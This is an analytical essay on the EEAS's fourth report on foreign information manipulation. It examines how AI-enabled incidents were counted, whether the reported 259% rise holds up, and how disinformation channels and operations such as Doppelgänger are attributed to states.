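Some of these traces are stronger evidence of AI use than others. A prompt in a file name shows that somebody used an image generator for that icon, and a stray prompt in an article is nearly as good evidence for text. Volume and timing show only that the work was automated, since an ordinary script connected to older translation software could publish just as quickly. The Domino Theory article *France Identifies Network of Fake News Sites Managed by Chinese State Media* reported that the sites' posting schedule matched CGTN's to the minute, which is better evidence of who ran the sites than of whether they used a language model.

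In this case, the strong and weak evidence agree. *Falsos Amigos*, a report by Graphika, a US company that investigates influence operations, examined 11 of the domains and 16 related social media accounts and concluded that they "almost certainly" used AI tools to translate and summarise the articles. Graphika published the report in August 2025, so the EEAS could draw on it. Few of the 540 incidents are likely to have received this much attention.

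In the Paperwall network, by contrast, the EEAS sees signs of automation but "no clear evidence of translation exploiting LLMs". Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) first exposed the network, which then consisted of at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries. The EEAS reports that the network has since added 108 domains and 15 languages, and that many of the sites now carry translations from Russian sources. The signs of automation are that the translations are poor, they appear within hours of the originals, and leftover titles and link texts sometimes reveal their sources.

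This distinction is sensible, but unfortunately the EEAS doesn't explain how it affects the count. Its chapter on Chinese operations' use of AI presents Paperwall as an example of one of the three ways China uses AI to produce content. Under DISARM, a Paperwall article could receive the code for machine translation even if no language model was involved. So the EEAS could defensibly have included a Paperwall incident in the 147 or left it out.

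Poor quality doesn't establish that an incident involved AI either. *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika's review of influence operations that use AI, lists poor grammar, broken text, watermarked profile pictures and stiff synthetic presenters among the typical signs. But bad grammar can come from a language model, an older translation program or a person writing in a foreign language. Watermarks and leftover prompts are more reliable signs, but they are also the easiest to remove. If an operator learns to check file names before publishing, outside observers may wrongly conclude that the operator has stopped using AI.

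An operation known to use AI may not use it in every incident. Recorded Future (2025) found that Storm-1516, also called CopyCop, had already set up over 300 websites in 2025 and used them to spread AI-generated content. The EEAS reports that Storm-1516 also used offline means to make videos, including footage of polling stations for the Moldovan elections. If a video like that appears on a site full of AI-written articles, an analyst who codes only the video would record no AI use, but one who codes the whole site would record it.

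### Why text is the hardest to confirm

AI-generated text is harder to identify than a cloned voice or a synthetic image. A person whose voice has been cloned can deny having said the words, and experts can compare the clip with genuine recordings. A synthetic image may have a watermark or a hand with six fingers. Text has no such visible signs. Some developers hide a statistical watermark in their models' choice of words, and it survives copying and pasting. But editing or translating the text weakens the watermark, and an operator can choose a model that doesn't add one. In its third report, the EEAS considered AI-generated text probably in use but hard to confirm, and a year later it described such text as routine.

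The EEAS notes that AI texts in FIMI follow near-identical templates, with the same style in every language. This suggests AI use, but people who work from a template also produce near-identical texts. The DISARM Foundation's examples are also inconclusive. In one, from *Technique T0085.008*, accounts posted comments in odd Hebrew with the wrong grammatical gender. The investigators inferred machine translation but acknowledged that there was "no official way to confirm" it. Such mistakes are also becoming less useful as evidence, because newer models make fewer of them.

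Detection software is another way to identify AI-written text. A detector estimates how closely a text resembles the output of language models. It can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or pass AI writing as human (a false negative). Recent research suggests that the best detectors are better than their reputation. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of various genres and lengths, some written by people and others by several language models. The commercial tools did better than the open-source one. The best of them, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both errors, even for passages of fifty words or fewer. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more of the AI text.

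People with practice can also be good at detecting AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked annotators to judge 300 English non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, fewer than most of the detectors in the comparison.

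Neither result transfers directly to FIMI. The researchers knew where each text came from, whereas an article on a false news site may be a Russian original that one program translated, another shortened and a person corrected. It isn't clear how such a text should be classified, let alone whether a detector would classify it correctly. Good results on English articles are also weak evidence of how well a detector would work on short posts in Armenian.

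Even a very accurate detector can distort a count of incidents, because its error rate applies to each text and an incident can contain many. If an incident has 80 texts, all written by people, and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. In a year with 540 such incidents and no AI use, analysts who counted an incident as AI-enabled when at least one text was flagged would mislabel about 178 of them. If they required at least three flagged texts, the expected number would fall to about four.

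This example exaggerates the danger, since many of the EEAS's observables are videos, images or near-copies of the same post, and a careful analyst would double-check a single flag. But it shows why it matters to set a minimum amount of AI use for calling an incident AI-enabled, which the EEAS doesn't publish.

Requiring strong evidence of AI use can make the count too low. Suppose 200 incidents contain AI-written text, but analysts accept only leftover prompts and error messages as proof. If operators leave such traces in a quarter of cases, the analysts will correctly count 50 incidents and miss the other 150.

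For example, Debunk.org investigated the Sprinter network, a group of pro-Kremlin accounts on X. Its report includes at least 60 posts that Pangram identified as AI-generated, and the network received the code for AI-generated text on that basis. One account alone posted between 140 and 533 times a day, so 60 posts could be less than half a day's output from that account. The posts are good evidence that the network used AI, but not of how much it used.

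### Three borderline cases

Suppose a genuine newspaper in Norland reports that Selmark's port needs expensive repairs. The marketing firm uses a language model to translate the article, then publishes the translation on the false *Harbour Post* without naming the source. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0085.001* tells analysts to code this as machine translation rather than AI-generated text. The incident would probably still count as AI-enabled, because the EEAS lists translation among the uses of AI.

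But the article is accurate, and the deception lies entirely in the counterfeit newspaper. A human translator could have produced the same page. The term "AI" is also ambiguous. Google Translate has run on neural networks since 2016, so nearly all machine translation is now AI if the term is read literally. An analyst who reserves the label for large language models would exclude some of it, if they could tell the tools apart.

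In the next case, an employee of the firm writes every post by hand, but one of the twenty X accounts has an AI-generated portrait as its profile picture. The incident would probably count, because DISARM has a code for this and the EEAS mentions synthetic images that make fake accounts look more credible. The technique is older than ChatGPT. The examples in the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0145.002* include a network from Belarus that Meta removed in 2021, whose fake journalists and activists had profile photos that were probably synthetic. Another example is "Wilson Edwards", a supposed Swiss biologist whom Chinese state media quoted that year on the origins of COVID-19 and who almost certainly didn't exist.

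An invented face helps an operator because a reverse image search won't lead to a real person. But the port affair would have gone much the same way with a profile picture that showed no face. A yes-or-no label puts it in the same category as a fabricated confession in the minister's voice, which seems odd.

The hardest case is an article on the false *Harbour Post* that reads as if a language model wrote it. It is fluent and repetitive, and a detector gives it a high score, but it contains no leftover prompts. DISARM's published examples suggest that analysts may apply a code when AI use is probable but unproven. In those examples, the Belarusian photos were only "likely" synthetic, and an audio clip that Spamouflage posted of a Taiwanese candidate was "almost certainly" synthetic. An analyst who follows these examples could apply the code for AI-generated text. A stricter analyst would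 leave it out and perhaps note the suspicion elsewhere. Debunk.org recommends keeping the evidence next to each code so that a colleague can check it. That would help here, but a published total includes only the final decision.

These choices can greatly change the reported share of AI-enabled incidents. Suppose Selmark's analysts record ten incidents in a year. One has a cloned voice, two have AI translations of real articles, two have AI profile pictures, one has a suspicious text, and four have no sign of AI. Counting only the cloned voice gives an AI share of 10%. Adding the translations and profile pictures raises it to 50%, and adding the suspicious text makes it 60%. If the analysts switched from the narrowest rule to the broadest the next year, the reported share would rise sixfold even if Norland had changed nothing.

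## How is the rise from 41 to 147 calculated?

The EEAS counted 41 AI-enabled incidents in its 2024 data and 147 in its 2025 data. The increase is 106 incidents, and 106 / 41 = 2.585, which the EEAS reports as growth of "approximately 259%".

An increase of 259% means the later count is about 3.6 times the earlier one, so "tripling" rounds it down. Because the baseline is small, a difference of one incident changes the percentage noticeably. With 40 incidents in the 2024 data, the growth would be about 268%, and with 42 it would be 250%.

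The EEAS also recorded more incidents overall, but this explains very little of the rise. If the AI share had stayed the same, the 540 incidents of 2025 would have included about 44 AI-enabled ones, three more than before.

| | 2024 data | 2025 data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 505 | 540 | +7% |
| AI-enabled incidents | 41 | 147 | +259%, or 3.6 times as many |
| AI-enabled share | 8.1% | 27.2% | 3.4 times as high |
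| Incidents without recorded AI use | 464 | 393 | −15% |

The share grew by 235%, or 19 percentage points, to 27%. One EEAS graphic puts "+259%" next to the 27%, where readers could easily mistake it for the growth in the share, but it is the rise from 41 to 147.

The fall in incidents without AI, shown in the last row of the table, could have several explanations. Manipulators may have replaced older methods with AI. Analysts may have applied an AI code in 2025 to the kind of incident they would have left without one in 2024. Or, if analysts' time limits how many incidents they can record, the additional AI cases may have left them less time to record others, even if there was as much conventional manipulation as before.

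The rise from 41 to 147 is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the way incidents cluster around elections and other events. If incidents occurred independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying increase would be about 2.5 to 5.1 times. Clustering should make that range somewhat wider.

### Two periods with a gap between them

The EEAS compares 2025 with "2024", but the earlier data run from 4 November 2023 to 4 November 2024. The EEAS used the label "2024" in its web summary, while the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'*, a news article on the launch of the third report, correctly gave the period as November to November. The fourth report covers 1 January to 31 December 2025, so neither report covers the 57 days from 5 November to 31 December 2024.

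In those weeks, Romania held the first round of its presidential election, on 24 November, and its Constitutional Court annulled the result, on 6 December, over suspected manipulation. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, named the election among the targets when she presented the third report, according to the Irish Examiner. But that report's data end 20 days before the first round, so they could include only manipulation from the run-up. The fourth report's data include the repeat election of May 2025. Moldova's presidential runoff, on 3 November 2024, took place one day before the third report's data end.

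The second report's data run until 30 November 2023, and their last 27 days overlap with the first 27 days of the third report's data. In the second report, the EEAS mentions a synthetically altered video from November 2023 made to persuade Ukrainians to launch a coup. If the analysts recorded it as an incident, it may be in both totals.

The gap also affects the growth rate. The two periods are almost equally long, but their midpoints, in early May 2024 and early July 2025, are about 14 months apart. The 259% is therefore growth over about 14 months rather than a year. Converting it to an annual rate requires an assumption about how the count changed in between. If the count multiplied by the same factor every month, the factor for 12 months would be 147/41 raised to the power 12/13.9, or about 3.0.

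On that assumption, there would have been about 49 AI-enabled incidents in calendar 2024, roughly 12 of them in the missing 57 days, and the number would have grown by about 200% from 2024 to 2025. The actual number for those 57 days could be well above 12 if the Romanian election attracted many AI-enabled incidents, or below 12 if most of the growth came later in 2025. So "about threefold" is a better estimate of year-on-year growth than 3.6 times, though most people who say "tripled" do so for a different reason.

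### How firm is the baseline of 41?

In its third report, the EEAS wrote of "around 41 cases". An estimate would normally be rounded to 40, so the analysts may have had a precise count but been unsure about a few cases. The Irish Examiner later reported the figure without "around", and the EEAS itself used a plain 41 to calculate the growth. If the right number was between 38 and 44, the growth was between 234% and 287%.

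The two figures are comparable only if the analysts counted the same things in both years. In the third report, the EEAS named deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) and automated dissemination as the main uses of AI, and it treated AI-generated text as unconfirmed. In the fourth, it also described the use of AI for text, images and translation. The wording had also changed after the second report, in which the EEAS counted incidents "using AI-generated media", a phrase that seems to leave out automated dissemination.

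The analysts may have applied a wider definition in 2025, but the EEAS has not said so. The longer list of examples could instead reflect a change in what the manipulators did. If more operations began to translate articles with language models, the EEAS would write about translation whether or not its rules had changed. The 2024 rules may already have allowed analysts to count AI-generated text when they had firm evidence, even if they rarely did so.

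Outsiders can't tell how many of the other 464 incidents in the 2024 data would have qualified by the standards of 2025. They can calculate how much it would matter:

| 2024 baseline | Extra incidents out of the 464 | AI share in 2024 data | Growth to 147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (published) | 0 | 8.1% | 259% |
| 60 | 19 (4%) | 11.9% | 145% |
| 82 | 41 (9%) | 16.2% | 79% |
| 137 | 96 (21%) | 27.1% | 7% |

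If the baseline were 137, AI-enabled incidents would have grown by 7%, the same rate as incidents overall, so their share would not have risen. For that to be true, about one in five of the 464 incidents would have to be uncounted AI-enabled incidents, and the published count would have missed 70% of the AI-enabled incidents in the sample. Missing that many seems unlikely for cloned voices and synthetic videos, but it is more plausible for text, which is hard to confirm as AI-generated.

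Doubling the baseline would take much less. Adding one in eleven of the 464 incidents to it would be enough, and would cut the growth from 259% to 79%. That would still be a substantial increase, but it would hardly justify the word "exponentially".

Another way to run the test is to keep the 41 and apply a narrower standard to 2025. If a third of the 147 incidents qualified only because of AI-generated text or translation, 98 would remain, and the growth would be 139%. For the share to stay at 8.1%, the narrower standard would have to exclude about 103 of the 147. The fourth report describes a video with a politician's cloned voice, which would surely have counted in 2024. It also describes an article that the Falsos Amigos websites had translated and paraphrased from CGTN, which might not have counted unless a leftover prompt showed that AI was used.

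### More AI use, better detection or broader coding?

Three changes could each have raised the count. Manipulators may have used AI in more incidents, analysts may have become better at noticing it, and the EEAS may have begun to count more kinds of use. The effects multiply:

recorded AI-enabled incidents = incidents that used AI × share in which analysts noticed it × share of those that the rules counted

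Moderate increases in all three can together produce a large rise. If each increased by 53%, the recorded number would grow by a factor of 1.53³, or about 3.6. Actual AI use would then have risen by about half, while the published figure rose by 259%.

The fourth report contains good evidence that manipulators did use more AI. According to the EEAS, Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned operation that mainly posts videos impersonating media outlets and other sources, became much more active in 2025. It produced more than 700 videos that year, with a peak of 20 in one day. Storm-1516's sources almost doubled their output. Both operations used advanced voice cloning, which the EEAS describes as a step beyond the generic AI voiceovers that threat actors had used before. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage, which had relied on poorly edited pictures to discredit dissidents, now made AI-assisted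 videos that impersonated them.

Better detection probably doesn't explain much of the increase in AI videos. The EEAS writes that average viewers could easily identify the videos from Overload and Storm-1516 as inauthentic, so professional analysts would presumably have noticed comparable videos a year earlier.

The number of AI-enabled incidents can rise without more operations adopting AI. If an operation uses a cloned voice in every incident, and analysts record 20 of its incidents one year and 40 the next, the AI count rises by 20 although nobody has changed their methods. Overload and Storm-1516 both expanded in 2025, so some of the 106 additional incidents may have arisen this way. The EEAS doesn't publish the number of AI-enabled incidents for each operation, so it isn't possible to say how many.

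Better detection is a more plausible explanation of the rise for text. Analysts had better tools in 2025 than in 2024, and they could draw on more investigations by others, such as Graphika's report on Falsos Amigos. Better detection has also raised a count before, as the EEAS largely credited its new method for the near-doubling of all recorded incidents in 2023.

Detection can also affect the count earlier, when analysts choose which cases to pursue. In January 2024, the EEAS wrote that AI was "not (yet) the biggest threat" and warned that manipulators might add AI elements to an otherwise obscure attack to get media coverage. If this tactic worked, it could have drawn analysts' attention as well as journalists'. An AI-enabled incident would then have been more likely to enter the database than an equally serious one without AI. The EEAS has not reported any such preference, and readers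 cannot check for one using its published data.

The most direct way to separate the three causes would be for the EEAS to re-examine its 2024 incidents in two steps. Analysts would first look for AI use with the tools of 2025 but count it by the rules of 2024, and then count it again by the rules of 2025. Suppose the first step raised the 2024 number from 41 to 60 and the second raised it from 60 to 82. Better detection would account for a factor of 1.5, broader coding for 1.4, and more AI use for the remaining 1.8, from 82 to 147. (The real factors may be very different.)

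The EEAS could get a rough answer by rechecking a random sample of 100 of the 464 incidents, preferably mixed with incidents from 2025 so that the analysts didn't know which year each one came from. If about 4 of the 100 involved AI, the comparable baseline would be around 60. If about 21 did, it would be around 137, and the rise in the share would disappear. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second, which is small enough to distinguish the two. Deleted posts would be less of a problem than usual, since the analysts archive what they find.

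Some simpler figures would also help:

- **Counts by type of AI use.** If cloned voices and synthetic videos rose as fast as the total, a wider definition could not be the main cause. If nearly all the growth was in text and translation, it could be.
- **Counts by month.** A new coding rule would probably show up as a sudden jump on the date it took effect, and wider use of AI as a more gradual rise. Monthly counts would also fill the 57-day gap.
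- **Counts by operation.** These would show whether many operations adopted AI or a few heavy users became busier.

### Did AI use grow "exponentially"?

In the foreword to the fourth report, Kallas writes that the use of AI tools in FIMI incidents "has increased exponentially" compared with the year before. She may have meant only "very fast", the everyday sense of the word. In mathematics, growth is exponential if a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval. Two data points cannot show this, because both an exponential curve and a straight line fit any two positive numbers.

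A straight line through 41 and 147 gives about 238 AI-enabled incidents in 2026, while an exponential curve gives about 442. If the total number of incidents stayed at 540, the exponential forecast would put the AI-enabled share at 82%. A year later, the curve would reach about 1,330 AI-enabled incidents, more than twice that total. Growth at this rate therefore couldn't last long unless the EEAS recorded far more incidents overall.

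In the second report, the EEAS put the number of incidents with AI-generated media at "less than 20" out of 750, which gives a third, imprecise data point of at most 19 for the year to the end of November 2023. The count then rose by between 22 and 41 to reach the third report's total of 41, and by another 106 to reach the fourth report's 147. The second increase was much larger than the first, so the rise was not linear.

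Whether an exponential curve fits depends on the exact number behind "less than 20". Growth at a steady threefold a year would imply about 15 incidents in the second report's period. If there were 19, growth has since sped up, and if there were only 8, it has slowed down. The growth rate of the AI share fell whatever the exact number was. The share was at most 2.5% in the second report, then 8.1%, then 27.2%. Adjusted for the uneven intervals, it grew at least 3.5-fold a year at first and about 2.8-fold a year afterwards.

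These calculations assume that the EEAS counted the same thing each time, but the changes in wording make that doubtful. If it broadened its coding between the third and fourth editions, part of the last increase was a one-time jump, and neither curve would predict the next figure well.

### Misreported versions of the figure

The most serious error in circulation is to treat all 540 incidents the EEAS recorded in 2025 as AI-enabled, which overstates the AI count by a factor of 3.7. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service did this on 25 March 2026 and gave 180 as the figure for the year before. That is exactly a third of 540, so perhaps someone mistook the total for the AI count, had read elsewhere that AI use had tripled, and divided 540 by three. Odessa Journal's *EU warns of rising foreign information attacks, focus on Ukraine and NATO* also gave 540 as the number of AI-enabled incidents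 and called it three times more than the previous year.

The Foreign Intelligence Service could have avoided this mistake. Five days earlier, another Ukrainian body, the Center for Countering Disinformation, had correctly reported 540 as the total number of recorded cases, according to Kohanets in *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows*.

Odessa Journal's *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe*, which cites the broadcaster TVP World, makes a smaller error about the size of the increase. It correctly reports the 147 incidents and the 259% increase, but says that AI-based interference "nearly tripled", when by the EEAS's count it more than tripled. "Nearly tripled" would be correct if the 2025 count were 259% of the earlier one, or about 106 incidents, instead of 259% higher.

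The *EEAS FIMI Report Infographic*, by the think tank Beyond the Horizon, shows "+259% growth" under the heading "Synthetic Content Evolution in 2025", which suggests that the amount of AI-generated material grew by that much. The percentage is the increase in the number of AI-enabled incidents the EEAS counted, and the average incident was smaller in 2025 (about 80 observables, down from 135). If AI-enabled incidents were of average size in both years, they contained about 5,500 observables in the 2024 data and 11,700 in the 2025 data, an increase of 112%. These totals include every observable in the incidents, whether or not AI produced it. The EEAS has not published a count of AI-generated items for either year.

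## How does the EEAS link a channel or an incident to a state?

The EEAS attributed 29% of the 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China. A single post rarely shows who paid for it, so these attributions depend heavily on what analysts know about the channels. The EEAS classifies the channels using the FIMI Exposure Matrix from its third report.

### The four classes of channel

The matrix has four classes. In the fourth report, the EEAS applied them to about 3,000 of the most active channels of 2025. It published no breakdown for the other 7,500 or so.

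| Class | Connection to the state | Examples | Share of classified channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official state channel | A state body openly runs it | Russia's foreign ministry and its foreign intelligence service (SVR) | 2.5% |
| State-controlled outlet | The state openly controls it | Sputnik, TASS, RIA Novosti, CGTN | 7% |
| State-linked channel | A connection exists but is hidden | War on Fakes, a pro-Kremlin site that poses as a fact-checker | 4.5% |
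| State-aligned channel | It behaves like part of a state's operations, but nobody has established a link | Anonymous Telegram channels that circulate forged documents | 86% |

Each class has its own technical and behavioural indicators. Technical indicators are traces such as a domain registration, a hosting provider or a company's ownership records. Behavioural indicators are patterns in what a channel does, such as which sources it copies and how quickly.

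Linking an official channel to a state takes little investigation. In 2025, Russia's SVR issued statements under its own name that falsely accused the EU and NATO of plotting to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia. Analysts had to check the claims but already knew who had made them.

State control can be harder to establish, because funding alone doesn't prove it. The EEAS reports that Russia has budgeted 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) for state-controlled media in 2026, but the German government also funds a broadcaster, Deutsche Welle, whose editors are independent by law. Analysts therefore also need to know whether the state decides what an outlet publishes.

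In a summary of the matrix, the EEAS says that channels in the first three classes, the third of which is state-linked, can be attributed to a threat actor, while those in the fourth, state-aligned, can't necessarily be. To place a channel in one of the first three classes, analysts need evidence of an actual connection, such as a payment or a registration record. For state-aligned channels, they have only systematic alignment and similar behaviour.

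Similar behaviour can have innocent causes. Suppose a retired man in Selmark distrusts the EU and shares stories from Norland's state broadcaster every morning. He would appear in many incidents alongside Norland's channels, and analysts might well call his account state-aligned, although nobody pays or instructs him. Requiring systematic alignment excludes people who share such a story once, but it doesn't exclude someone who shares them as regularly as he does.

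The fourth report blurs the distinction between state-linked and state-aligned channels by grouping them together as "covert assets", and it concludes that most FIMI infrastructure is hidden or inauthentic. That may be true of most state-aligned channels, since many belong to networks of fake accounts. But calling a channel a covert asset implies that somebody is using it, and the EEAS has not established who, if anyone, is using the state-aligned channels.

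The published shares are also inconsistent. On one page, state-aligned channels make up 86% of the total, which leaves 14% attributed. On another page, which describes the network graph, Russian-attributed channels make up 7%, Chinese-attributed channels 2% and state-aligned channels 91%. The most likely explanation is that the 91% includes state-linked channels by mistake, because state-linked and state-aligned channels together make up 90.5%. With 3,000 channels, the difference between 86% and 91% is about 150.

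### The ownership trail of Falsos Amigos

The Falsos Amigos websites, which republish CGTN's articles as their own, show how evidence can take a channel over the line. About twelve sites looked like independent news outlets in different countries. Investigators connected them to the Chinese state in three steps:

1. The sites share a core node, a subdomain of a domain called videostory.
2. A company named Global International Video Communications (GIVC) registered that domain.
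3. GIVC is state-owned, and the state broadcasters China Central Television (CCTV) and CGTN established it.

The second and third steps rely on registration and ownership records, which are good technical evidence. The first step needs more care because a website can connect to a subdomain in different ways. Anybody could set up a site that loads a video from the subdomain, but if the site's own publishing system runs there, its operator almost certainly has access to GIVC's servers. The EEAS writes that the network's infrastructure further reflects the connection to GIVC, but it doesn't describe the individual links.

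The sites' publication times closely match CGTN's, and this behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. An outsider could produce the match by automatically copying CGTN's website, but would be much less likely to also happen to use a subdomain belonging to a company that CGTN helped to set up.

By the logic of the matrix, the sites are state-linked. They can't be official channels or openly state-controlled outlets, because they hide the connection, and the ownership trail is too specific for mere alignment. (The traces of AI on the sites play no part in this, as anyone can use an image generator.)

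The evidence links the websites to GIVC, a state-owned company, but doesn't show whether an official in Beijing ordered them or GIVC's managers built them to meet a target for overseas traffic. Analysts can classify the sites without knowing this, but a government would need to know it to accuse the Chinese leadership.

### Grouping activity before anyone knows who runs it

Ownership is rarely this easy to trace. More often, analysts repeatedly recognise the same methods and resources without knowing who is behind them. They can record these as an Information Manipulation Set (IMS), a concept that VIGINUM developed and the EEAS adopted. An IMS is a collection of behaviours, tools, TTPs and resources that analysts presume to come from one threat actor, "which may be unknown".

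VIGINUM's French term is *mode opératoire informationnel*, or informational modus operandi. A booklet of the agency's definitions, on the website of the Académie de Grenoble, a French education authority, also defines smaller units. An information operation is a one-off use of certain websites, accounts and TTPs for a tactical objective, and a campaign is a set of such operations with a strategic objective. The definition that VIGINUM and the EEAS share puts information operations and incidents at the same level.

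Suppose that, four months after the port affair, a fake copy of another Selmark newspaper appears. It has the same page template as the false *Harbour Post*, and its owner registered the domain through the same reseller. Analysts still don't know about Norland's marketing firm, but they can put both cases in one IMS and give it a name. If a leaked invoice later identifies the firm, they can attribute every incident in the set to it. EUvsDisinfo describes this as attributing operations "collectively rather than in isolation". But if somebody else made the second copy, analysts will wrongly blame the firm for that too.

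A working group applied the IMS concept to Russian operations against European audiences. Its report, EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026), distinguishes three levels of analysis. The tactical level consists of data on incidents, the operational level covers narratives and infrastructure, and the strategic level connects the activity to threat actors and their intentions. The IMS belongs to the operational level. According to EU DisinfoLab, incident monitoring had grown rapidly, but it was unclear how operations related to each other, which led to duplicate reports and an inflated impression of scale.

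Seven organisations endorsed the report, including the EEAS, VIGINUM and the German foreign ministry, though not necessarily every position in it. CheckFirst's *A collective approach to documenting the supply chain of disinformation* also recommends the IMS for technical attribution, after applying it to data from the company's own investigations. But CheckFirst belonged to the working group, so its recommendation isn't an independent test of whether two teams would sort the same incidents into the same sets.

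In the fourth report, the EEAS calls an IMS "the digital signature of a threat actor". The phrase is misleading because one actor can have several signatures. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a sanctioned Moscow firm, runs three of the five sets that the working group examined (Doppelgänger, Media Brands/RRN and Undercut), and they differ in their tactics, channels and focus. The EEAS also isn't entirely consistent in using the term. It lists Falsos Amigos among the key IMSs on one page and calls it "a small infrastructure" on the next, although by its own definition an infrastructure is only a possible part of an IMS.

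Different actors can also share resources. The EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that amplified posts from both Spamouflage, which is aligned with China, and Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia. Accounts outside the two operations' own networks almost never did this systematically, which suggests that the fake accounts belonged to a service for hire and received lists of posts to boost. If Norland's firm had rented its twenty X accounts from such a service, the same accounts could promote a diet pill or another government's propaganda the next week. Analysts who grouped incidents by account alone would combine the work of unrelated customers.

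### Who runs Doppelgänger?

Doppelgänger is the best-known Russian operation with named operators. EU DisinfoLab first exposed it in September 2022. It has copied the websites of news outlets including *Der Spiegel*, *Le Point* and *Die Welt*. The imitation was obvious, but it wasn't enough to identify who made the copies.

Public attributions can stop at different points between the copied website and a government. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a joint report from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga and its Ukrainian counterpart, describe four degrees of precision:

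- The operators are based in a certain country.
- They are associated with a certain organisation, but it is unclear whether they act on government policy.
- The organisation is connected to a government or acts on its behalf, as a procurement contract might show.
- Named individuals work for the organisation on the government's behalf.

In its fourth report, the EEAS names SDA and a second company, Struktura, as the operators of Doppelgänger. Linking these companies to the Russian state requires further evidence. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, states that Russian companies carry out the operation on behalf of the presidential administration.

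In 2025, the EEAS recorded new domains that imitated the Ukrainian outlets Obozrevatel and UNIAN, and attributed them to Doppelgänger. Analysts can compare a new site with earlier ones, but Doppelgänger's methods have been public since 2022, and anyone can register a misspelled newspaper domain. As a method becomes better known, it becomes weaker evidence of who is using it, unless analysts also find something harder to copy, such as access to the same server.

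Uncertainty accumulates along such a chain, so an attribution to a state can be noticeably weaker than any of the steps that lead to it. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a new site belongs to Doppelgänger, 95% sure that SDA runs Doppelgänger, and 95% sure that SDA does so for the Kremlin. If each figure assumes that the previous steps are correct, the probability that the Kremlin is behind the site through this chain is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be higher.

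The network graph in the fourth report connects two channels if they took part in the same incident, but attribution doesn't depend only on how close a channel is to known ones. Doppelgänger's cluster is largely isolated from the other sets, yet its operators are known. Evidence about companies and contracts can identify an operator even without links in the graph. Storm-1516 helps connect the Russian core of the graph with regional clusters, but the EEAS still describes it as unattributed. Even for an operator near the centre, hundreds of shared incidents may not be enough for identification.

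### Four different judgements

People use the word "attribution" for several decisions that need different evidence. The port affair shows how they differ:

| Judgement | What it settles | In the port affair |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a channel | The channel's lasting connection to a state | The false *Harbour Post* is state-linked, because Norland's trade ministry paid for its domain |
| Attributing an incident | Who was responsible for a particular action | Norland was behind the bribery story |
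| Attributing an IMS | Who runs a persistent operation | The marketing firm runs the network of false newspapers |
| Making a public accusation | Whether a government will name the culprit | Selmark's foreign minister blames Norland at a press conference |

A correct classification doesn't guarantee a correct attribution. Suppose a student in Selmark invents a hoax and Norland's state broadcaster repeats it. The broadcaster is a state-controlled outlet, so Norland is responsible for repeating the hoax, but Norland didn't create it. A record marked only "attributed to Norland" would hide that difference.

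Identifying the operator of an IMS doesn't always establish a state's role either. VIGINUM linked the Pravda network to the company TigerWeb in 2024, and the EU has sanctioned TigerWeb for its FIMI activities. Yet in the fourth report, the EEAS calls the network "Russia-aligned", while it describes Doppelgänger as an operation run by sanctioned companies. The wording may differ because the evidence differs, or because the EEAS doesn't use its terms consistently.

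The first three judgements are technical attribution, which analysts can do and revise as evidence comes in. A public accusation is political, and the EEAS said in its third report that the final decision on attribution is a political one. France divides the work similarly. According to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, VIGINUM analyses the methods used in inauthentic activity, and the process leads to attribution to a foreign power where appropriate.

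Governments have reasons to depart from their analysts' conclusions. A minister may stay silent to protect an informant or a trade negotiation, or may accuse another state based on intelligence the public can't see. The fourth report describes EU sanctions as a political and administrative process in which the Council relies on attribution, intelligence and diplomatic assessment. A listing therefore shows that all the member states were willing to act, but it isn't a criminal conviction.

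The EEAS's percentages, such as the 29% of incidents it attributes to Russia, are best read as technical attributions made in bulk. Member states' governments are very unlikely to have discussed each of those incidents, and according to the report's disclaimer, the analysis reflects "the authors' judgments" and may be revised. The figures can still sound like political accusations because a diplomatic service publishes them with a foreword by the EU's foreign policy chief.

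The disclaimer also says that the activity in the data was associated with FIMI "through public reporting or independent analytical attribution". Some of the evidence therefore comes from outside the EEAS. For Falsos Amigos, the EEAS cites Graphika's investigation, so if both organisations name the same operator, their findings aren't necessarily independent.

### What the EEAS doesn't publish

Most incidents involve several channels, which can belong to different classes. The EEAS doesn't publish its rule for assigning a mixed incident to a state, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the result.

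Suppose Selmark's analysts record ten incidents in a year. In two of them, Norland's embassy publishes a false claim and fifty anonymous accounts spread it. In three, an anonymous Telegram channel starts the story, and a day later Norland's state broadcaster and dozens of anonymous accounts repeat it. The other five involve only channels with no established link to any state.

| Rule for attributing an incident to Norland | Incidents attributed |
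|---|---|
| A Norland-attributed channel published first | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| At least one Norland-attributed channel took part | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Most of the channels are attributed to Norland | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The first rule identifies the apparent source but can miss a state that plants a story through an anonymous account. The second catches that case if a known channel joins in, but it also attributes a hoax to a state whose broadcaster merely picked it up. The third lets an operation avoid attribution by using enough fake accounts. Analysts may well decide case by case, which lets them use everything they know but makes it harder for others to reproduce the percentage.

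The closest published guidance on attributing an incident is the pilot study's requirement that attributed channels play a significant role in it. But the EEAS used this requirement to select incidents, and it would need to define "significant" to turn the requirement into a rule for attribution.

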